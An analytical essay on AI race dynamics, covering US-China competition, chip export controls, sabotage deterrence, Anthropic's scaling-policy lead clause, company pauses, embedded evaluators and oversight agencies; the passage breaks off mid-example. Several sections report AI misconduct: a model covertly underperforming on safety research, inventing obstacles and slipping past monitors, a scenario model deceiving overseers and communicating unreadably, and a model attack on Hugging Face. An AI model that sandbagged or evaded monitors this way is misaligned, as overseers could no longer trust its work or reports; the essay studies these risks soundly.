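If China isn't racing to build superintelligence, an American push to get there first could cause it to start. Rendall and colleagues cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that Americans have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which would be odd in a secret national project. Anthropic, however, points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has put into AI and chips, and to the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to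 coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both accounts can be true, because a country can want strong AI for its economy and army without trying to reach superintelligence first.

Astral Codex Ten describes the Chinese strategy as "fast follow". Under this strategy, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind while it spends about a decade catching up on chips, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. On this reading, Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would be more worried about coming second.

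Chinese state media rejected Amodei's September proposal. China Daily, the government's English-language newspaper, called it a coordinated attempt to hold back China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," it wrote. Alberto quotes the Global Times in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as calling the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The reaction is understandable, since Amodei had asked for tighter limits on China's chips in the same essay. But China Daily also wanted China and the United States to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

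Official Chinese writing increasingly expresses worry about AI itself. Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may escape human control. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This makes it harder to claim that Beijing would ignore the danger. But an essay for party members doesn't commit the government to anything, and a leadership that takes superintelligence seriously might also become less willing to come second.

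Bauschard worries about this last possibility. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Beijing could therefore feel pressed to act during a lead that Washington regards as extra time.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes making this danger a source of stability between states. It calls the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state gets close to AI that would let it dominate the others, those others have good reason to sabotage the project. They could start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the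 data centres as a last resort. The paper reasons that since every state expects this, none will try to build such a system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study because it could gain time for safety work, but they see several problems:

- Better algorithms and cheaper chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres. Sabotage could delay dangerous AI but probably couldn't prevent it forever.
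- A well-protected project might be able to resist hacking. The only remaining threat would be missiles, which could start a nuclear war.
- Each side has to judge how close the other is. A state that wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system might attack for nothing.
- Deterrence works only if both sides already believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that thinks it is an ordinary product won't expect an attack.
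- States might build AI that is good at fighting rivals and seeking power, which could make misalignment worse.

They also doubt that the cyberattacks would work, since even states at war have rarely managed to do severe, targeted damage this way. They don't reject deterrence, though, because a race also risks nuclear escalation, and they can't say which risk is greater.

If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, the United States would need enough of a lead to test its systems properly, but not so much that China felt it had to attack. That would conflict with a policy of keeping the lead as large as possible. It might help if the leader could prove it was using its extra time for safety, because a rival has less reason to sabotage a project that has slowed down.

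### Slowing the rival with chip controls

A country can also extend its lead by slowing its rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Like better security, such controls can help a leader stay ahead without speeding up anyone's AI development.

The controls have made chips scarcer in China. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The Council on Foreign Relations made generous assumptions about Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and still expected it to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also lacks the fast memory these chips need, and only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year used Chinese-made memory.

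But China uses far more computing power than it makes. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. An earlier estimate equated each doubling of computing power with a little over three months of lead, so losing the American chips would set China back by about five months. That is a rough upper limit on what perfect enforcement could add to the lead, since China already has many of those chips.

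Chinese companies buy some of their chips legally. In January 2026 the United States began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. The Chinese government then told companies to hold off on buying them, to protect its own chip industry. The companies instead bought more than a million gaming and design cards, which fall just below the legal limits.

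Smugglers bring in other chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Huang said Nvidia had not broken the rules. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, had smuggled chips, though Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after someone blocked Nvidia's inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

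Enforcing export controls can work. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

The largest gap in the controls is that Chinese companies can legally rent the best American chips in data centres abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls work only if officials can check who uses a chip, catch resale through third countries and block remote access, and that the rules provide no way to do any of this. Congress is considering several bills to tighten the controls, including the Chip Security Act and the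 Remote Access Security Act. But Beijing can retaliate. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Washington has become cautious because it fears losing Chinese rare earths, which weapons makers need.

The United States has also tried to control models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter that required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The rule was meant to protect a lead, but it took the leader's best systems away from people who might have used them for defence.

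### Do the controls push China towards its own chips?

Critics of export controls say the controls give China a reason to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But spending and patents don't show that a company can make good chips in large numbers, which Huawei so far cannot do.

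Anthropic replies that China launched its main programmes for chip independence years before the controls. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 even when Washington allowed them, which supports Anthropic's argument. Selling more chips may therefore do little to keep China dependent. IFP likewise expects Beijing to guarantee demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States does, so American sales would add to China's supply without replacing its own production. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and Anthropic competes with the companies that would buy them.

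There is better evidence that controls have changed how Chinese developers work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to work on them, around the dates of major American policy decisions. Weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China, and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese research also moved towards methods that need less computing power. The timing is consistent with controls having encouraged open models, but doesn't prove that they did, because China was already promoting open software and DeepSeek's success would have attracted developers anyway.

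The chip controls may have lengthened the American lead, but if they also encouraged open-weight models, they harmed safety by increasing the number of models that anyone can strip of safeguards. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes, the controls also can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing a model it has already trained.

Whether the controls are worth it depends partly on when transformative AI arrives, a point Brookings takes from former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman. If it arrives within three years, a Chinese chip industry that needs ten years to catch up will be too late to matter, and delaying China by even a few months could be valuable. If it takes twenty years, the controls may have helped create a stronger and more independent rival.

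### Which of these claims can anyone test?

Researchers can test most of the claims about chips. They can count servers at customs, estimate Huawei's output, and check whether Chinese models fall further behind when a supply route closes. They could also test Anthropic's claim that close competition weakens safety by comparing how long companies test their models when a rival is close and when it is far behind. For that comparison, companies would have to publish when they finished training each model, which they often don't.

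The claims about governments are much harder to test, because nobody can run an experiment to find out whether China would attack rather than come second, or whether the United States would use its power well after winning. Past behaviour is some guide. The American government has approved sales of powerful chips to China, which suggests that it doesn't put the lead above everything else, but it did so for trade and diplomacy. The case for a democratic lead depends on the government being willing to give up some of that lead for safety, which it has not yet done.

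## Slowing down from the front, alone and by agreement

A company that is ahead can slow down by itself, without waiting for its government, and use the extra months for safety until its rivals catch up. It can also offer to slow down if they do, which would preserve its lead but requires their agreement and some way to check that they are keeping to it. By December 2026 Anthropic had tried slowing down by itself on a small scale and was campaigning for a joint slowdown.

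### When to use up a lead

A developer that has used up its lead on safety work has to get ahead of its rivals again to regain one. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer therefore advises a careful developer, which he also calls Magma, to save its lead for when it will be most useful. He thinks Magma should build more capable systems quickly until AI is noticeably speeding up its research. Until then, most of its safety effort should go into preparation: warning people about the danger, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and building extremely strong security.

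The case for waiting is that a month of delay yields more safety research once AI can do much of the work. Suppose AI will eventually let safety researchers work five times as fast. Slowing down for three months today allows three months of research, while the same delay later would allow the equivalent of fifteen. Saving the lead until then therefore yields more research on average, unless the chance of losing it in the meantime is above 80%.

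That chance may be high. Google held first place for less than three weeks in the autumn of 2026, and a company that plans to slow down in two years can't count on being ahead then. AI also can't do much to speed up some kinds of safety work, such as passing a law or building a secure data centre. Under Clymer's advice, Magma would also push the frontier forward until the right moment to slow down, which may make its rivals hurry.

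Clymer describes three ways the plan could end. Magma could build AI trustworthy enough to take over from its human safety researchers, or it could help bring about a long pause that other developers join. If neither is possible, it could shut down its own frontier work as a public warning, which he calls self-destruction.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems nobody can fully trust, sorts plans by how much time people are willing to spend on safety. His percentages are rough guesses from 2025.

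| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety | Guessed risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About ten years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which protects the American lead | One to three years | 13% |
| C | The leading company | Much of a two-to-nine-month lead | 20% |
| D | A few people inside the leading company | Very little | 45% |
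| E | Almost nobody | None | 75% |

The leading company may have an equally long lead under plans C and D, but it uses that lead for safety only under plan C. Greenblatt thinks this is worth 25 percentage points, about twice as much as going from plan C to plan A. Some of the difference probably has other causes, since a company that takes the danger seriously would also behave better in other ways.

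Greenblatt measures the lead in plan C against companies that are less willing to slow down. A company one month ahead of an equally careful rival and six months ahead of the nearest careless one therefore has a six-month lead, provided the careful rival slows down too.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes what a company might do with a much smaller lead. Its fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of China when evidence emerges that its best model is misaligned. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain slows down. It stops copies of the model from communicating in a form people can't read, catches the model deceiving its overseers, and shuts it down. It then returns to weaker systems and trains new ones to reason in readable English.

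OpenBrain doesn't have a big enough lead to do all this. The US government makes up the difference by giving OpenBrain the computers of its American rivals, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. No company could arrange that by itself. AI 2027 also warns that this ending isn't a recommendation and that it makes optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is.

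### What a few months buy

If AI can do safety research, even a short lead could be very useful. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

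The agents could measure each of these failures, so they could try many methods and keep whatever improved the score. Choosing what to work on is harder. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

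Tossing a coin for each of 92 pairs would match the experts on 40 to 60% of them in about 19 of 20 attempts. So even the best model's result is only weak evidence that it has any judgement of this kind, and the November results show no sign of improvement.

This limits how much AI can increase the research done during a lead. Suppose people spend a quarter of a typical project deciding what to do and whether to believe the results, and AI does the rest ten times as fast. The project then goes about three times as fast, so a three-month lead allows about nine months of ordinary research. If those decisions take up half of the project, the same lead allows only about five and a half months of research.

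A model may also do worse work on safety than on other research. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles on some safety projects without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

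If that gap held across a whole research programme, three months of Astra's safety work would produce about as much as two months of its capabilities work. A leader using Astra for safety work would then get less from it than a rival using the same model to go faster. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and thinks Astra should arguably have openly refused many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But Astra didn't refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed what it was doing. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

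A leader might therefore do best to spend its time on problems it can measure and on finding out whether its AI is trying. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists Amodei's priorities for the extra time as alignment, more careful day-to-day operations, understanding what happens inside models, and more testing.

### Anthropic's promise to slow down if it leads

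Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy implied that the company would stop training if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic then dropped that pledge, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes a narrower one, under the heading "Anthropic in the lead", which applies only if two conditions are met.

Anthropic must have a "highly capable" model, or be about to have one. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is so close to the second threshold that people could reasonably disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

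The promise also applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. Companies often keep their best models internal for months, so the evidence will usually be unclear. The policy doesn't define "soon".

If both conditions hold, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic needs clear evidence to start the delay, but can end it if it no longer believes its lead is significant.

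Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and regards any lead under two months as insignificant. It can delay for at most four months before its lead becomes insignificant, even if its rivals never speed up, because the delay itself uses up the lead. That is enough time if the safety argument takes three months to produce, but if it takes a year, the promise allows Anthropic to go ahead without it after four months.

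The promise can therefore bind Anthropic only when the lead is obvious and longer than the safety work requires. It caps what Anthropic can lose by being careful, which is probably why the company was willing to make it. Anthropic's other promises about competitors also have limits.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay for this? |
|---|---|---|
| It alone has a highly capable model, or soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes its lead is significant |
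| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more to copy | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Several companies are close and one is careless | Nothing specific | It would "strongly consider" pausing |

People who worry about a race usually have the last situation in mind, and one careless competitor is enough to produce it.

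Anthropic also judges for itself which situation it is in. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about whether a model's risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic. Outside experts must review a risk report on a highly capable model if the public version leaves out important information. None of these people can order Anthropic to treat itself as the leader.

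### Why Anthropic gave up the broader promise

Anthropic describes slowing down as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that its old policy had counted on models crossing clear danger thresholds. Instead, its models became good enough at biology that it could no longer show the risk was low, but it couldn't show the risk was high either. This gave it only weak evidence for persuading governments or other companies to act.

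Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the old policy put enormous pressure on Anthropic to judge its models harmless, because admitting that a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds could have forced the company to stop. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think it led the company to make unreasonable judgements. The next level of the policy seemed to require security against attacks by states, and he thought the company could achieve that in time only by pausing, perhaps for years.

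Karnofsky also thinks that some companies not far behind would treat a pause as an opportunity. This differs from an ordinary collective action problem, in which everyone would slow down if they could trust the others. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match its competitors when all of them are careful may never apply. Its promise about being in the lead would still stand, because that one doesn't depend on anyone else's goodwill.

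In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund object that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a company that stopped its own work would send a believable warning, whereas a report that admits a high risk and then justifies a release would get less attention. They also think companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now weaken them without adding anything in return. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should push harder for regulation.

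They still came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors lacked similar safeguards. They prefer an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. That seems right, but some people had taken the old promise as binding and now have less reason to believe the new one.

### OpenAI's promises

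OpenAI's 2018 charter covers the opposite situation, in which somebody else is ahead. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to individual agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

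If OpenAI kept this promise, it would help a careful leader more than any clause in Anthropic's policy would. The leader would lose a rival and gain that rival's chips and researchers, so it could slow down without falling behind. But OpenAI decides whether another company shares its values and how close that company is to AGI. Developers tend to believe they are the safest, so each could sincerely make such a promise and never find a rival that qualified.

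In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

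These policies can affect each other. If a careless company releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may relax its safeguards. Anthropic could then no longer say that all its competitors have strong safety measures, so its promise to match them would lapse too, without either company breaking its word.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that it would continue if the company wasn't satisfied by January. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

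Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time partly to move technical staff to security and alignment, and to build computing systems that protect its weights better. The Russian magazine Profile reports that more than 100 staff are now moving, on top of dozens in recent months, and that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller-scale model development continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

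Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. At METR's doubling time, the length of task a model can handle grows by about 30% in that period. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

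Tech Trenches also asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know the delay happened, since only the company knew the original date. Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in its share prospectus about the delay would have carried legal risk. But it had released new versions of its products in September and early November, and it alone decides when the safety work is good enough.

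Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly by itself because of a policy like Anthropic's. The November delay doesn't contradict him, because Amodei presented it as a voluntary choice rather than something the policy required. Amodei also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Companies have sometimes given up part of a lead, but so far they have done so by their leaders' choice and for months at most.

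### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic has also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, and says it would give people time to study each model before it helps build the next.

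The rule matters most if AI research becomes very fast. When a new generation takes four months to build, waiting 14 days adds at most about 12%. If a generation takes only one month, the same wait adds nearly half. It also limits how often one new model can help to build the next:

| Waiting period | Most links in such a chain per year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

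At today's pace, a 14-day wait barely slows anyone down, and the limit of 26 a year is far above anything a company can do now. A 90-day wait would be a real restriction, though a company could still use older models to keep improving its systems during the wait.

Anthropic exempts safety work from the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work, and RLHF shows how easily a safety method can turn into a capability. The exemption also lets a company use a new model for alignment research, where covert sabotage would do the most damage, in the first two weeks, when it understands the model least. Astra's poor work on safety projects shows that such sabotage could go unnoticed. But banning the new model from safety research as well would give up some of the help that the delay is supposed to make room for.

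### Inspectors inside the companies

Companies won't slow down together for long if each suspects the others of cheating. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company permanently host a team of outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

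Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI said it would follow. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei wrote in his November essay that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but thinks the companies are not giving evaluators everything employees can see, because they have trade secrets to protect. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the Associated Press that such arrangements remain voluntary and under the companies' control until the details are settled and public. An evaluator who depends on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it.

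Inspectors could still partly fix the problem with Anthropic's promise. A team with access to several companies could judge whether one of them was clearly ahead, without telling the others how far or why. Anthropic would then have better evidence about its lead and less freedom to interpret that evidence to suit itself.

### From one company to the whole industry

The idea of pausing together is older than Amodei's essays. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain work whenever a model fails. Other developers would learn of the failure and stop similar work, and all of them would resume only after studying the danger and putting safeguards in place. No one would gain an advantage by ignoring a warning, as long as every serious competitor took part.

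Amodei's plan would slow progress without stopping it. His second step, after the embedded evaluators, is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. The third is to negotiate with authoritarian states, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and then trying to agree on tests before release. He thinks a shared speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder to get, and a general slowdown or pause hardest of all.

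By November, he wanted much of this to be law. His five principles for American legislation are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

The leader would lose much less by waiting if a law made its competitors wait too. Anthropic could easily lose a three-month lead if it alone waited 90 days between models. If a law made every American company wait, they would stay in the same order and about as many months apart as before.

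Amodei's rivals responded warmly in September. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said the benefit would well outweigh the downsides. Alberto reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis, who was leading Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But supporting a collective slowdown didn't commit any of them to slowing down first, and Google kept releasing new frontier models until mid-November.

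### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a board committee oversees all three. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards.

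The accord takes up part of Amodei's first step but sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. It doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, so two companies could both comply while doing very different things. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord could later become the basis for a law, and it gives outside evaluation some support from a government that had rejected a slowdown.

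### Antitrust law

American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, so it is risky for AI companies to promise one another to release better models more slowly. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies might also have trouble defending an agreed slowdown on safety grounds.

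On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Public statements that happen to agree are not in themselves a contract, and each company can still decide to slow down by itself. But the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed talks that a real agreement would need.

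Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can test its own models without permission but may need it to set a common speed limit with competitors. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

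A law that required every company to wait would avoid the problem, since companies wouldn't need to make a deal with each other. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace themselves, with little preparation. A reader replied that no existing law gives anyone that power. If the reader is right, Congress would have to pass a new law first, and Amodei worries that AI is moving faster than legislation can.

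### Objections to pacing

Some critics think pacing would protect the companies already ahead. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's September essay that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argues that big laboratories can afford the lawyers to shape rules in their own favour. Freedom Bunker reports that he also objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

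The objection is stronger for some parts of the plan than for others. Audits and licensed tests could be a heavy burden for a company trying to reach the frontier for the first time, and a shared speed limit would tend to keep today's leaders in their current order. But a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would slow a leader such as Anthropic without slowing a company that is still catching up, such as Cohere.

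Others think a slowdown would help China. If a law slowed American companies by 25% and Chinese companies didn't slow at all, a seven-month American lead would last 28 months. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat too. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. The United States could therefore slow down modestly for a while without losing its lead, but it couldn't do so indefinitely.

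Some people think pacing is far too weak. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could continue safely, while leaving today's safe uses of AI alone. A full halt would need more coordination than a slowdown, and Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, calls even the coordination needed for a slowdown "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

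Mowshowitz supports many of Amodei's proposals but doubts they would be effective, because a company could technically comply with a reporting or testing rule without becoming safer. He also asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone joined it. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely.

The charge of weakness is hard to dismiss. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's six weeks are 6 to 12% of that time, and the company could hardly provide the rest alone without losing its lead.

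## How a leading developer could help oversight bodies find dangerous projects

The White House accord covers six companies, so a dangerous project could come from a company outside it. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines an oversight body that finds such projects and works with Magma, the careful leading developer in his scenario. He calls it IAIA, a name modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and says it could be anything from a private nonprofit to an international agency backed by a treaty.

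Karnofsky expects the agency's influence to come mainly from its reputation. It would attract the best experts and argue its recommendations well, and governments would follow them by default. He would rather it use judgement than follow fixed rules for responding to each kind of event. Legislatures could authorise some responses in advance so that governments can act quickly on its advice, and companies that rent out computing power could favour developers the agency endorses.

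A nonprofit would need each company's permission to monitor it, while a regulator could require companies to accept monitoring. The developers most likely to refuse may be the ones that most need watching, and some projects will be in countries where the oversight body has no authority. It therefore has to learn a lot about projects without inside access.

### What the agency needs to know

The agency has to find out who has enough computing power to build something dangerous, what they are training, how capable the resulting system is, and how safe it is. Each is harder to determine from outside than the one before.

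Computing power is the easiest part of a project to detect because large sites leave traces in chip orders, building permits and electricity contracts. If each advanced chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 50,000 of them need 75 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. But a power bill doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To learn what a project is training, the agency needs records, access to the site, or staff who will talk. The agency has to run the model to learn how capable the model is, and even the developer may not know whether it is safe.

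The agency also has to decide how much computing power is "enough". That depends on how much it takes to build a dangerous ability, which the first developer to build one knows before anyone else.

### What the leader knows first

Suppose Magma finds that a dangerous ability takes 50,000 chips and three months of training. The agency can then ignore most of the world's data centres. But if better methods cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds each year, a project could do the same with about 5,600 chips after two years. An agency still looking for sites with 50,000 chips would miss it. Magma can help by reporting how quickly the number of chips it needs is falling.

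Anthropic published a forecast of this kind in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), after finding that its Mythos model was unusually good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. The company predicted that many others would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which suggests that the early end of Anthropic's range was realistic.

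A warning like this is useful only while the leader is still ahead. If Magma has a three-month lead, and it takes Magma a month to recognise the danger in its own model and the agency another month to confirm it, governments have one month to act. A six-month lead would give them four. With the original three-month lead, halving both delays would give them two. Unless Magma can predict the ability from earlier models, it has to build the dangerous system before it can warn anyone.

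The leader can also supply tests for warning signs. It has seen which smaller abilities appeared shortly before the dangerous one, and what went wrong in its own models. An agency could look for the same signs in other projects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies a similar method from intelligence work, called "indications and warning", to the risk of people losing control of AI. Analysts decide in advance which visible events would probably come before a disaster, then watch for them.

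Reports of incidents and misuse, including embarrassing ones, add to this list. In August 2026, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Other developers and the agencies that oversee them can learn from that case which early signs to take seriously. Amodei wants the law to require prompt reports of safety incidents in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

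Finally, the leader can supply AI systems to do the searching. In Karnofsky's scenario, once Magma has a transformative system it trusts, the company helps the agency use it to track dangerous projects. The agency could have thousands of copies compare chip sales, electricity use, research papers, job advertisements and network traffic, which no human staff could read in full. Without the leader's systems, the agency might have weaker AI than the projects it was watching.

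### An example, from first signal to official action

Suppose Magma's unreleased model learns to break into well-defended company networks without help. Magma privately tells the agency that training this ability took 40,000 chips, three months and a very large number of simulated networks to practise on. Magma expects others to need at least six months to catch up.

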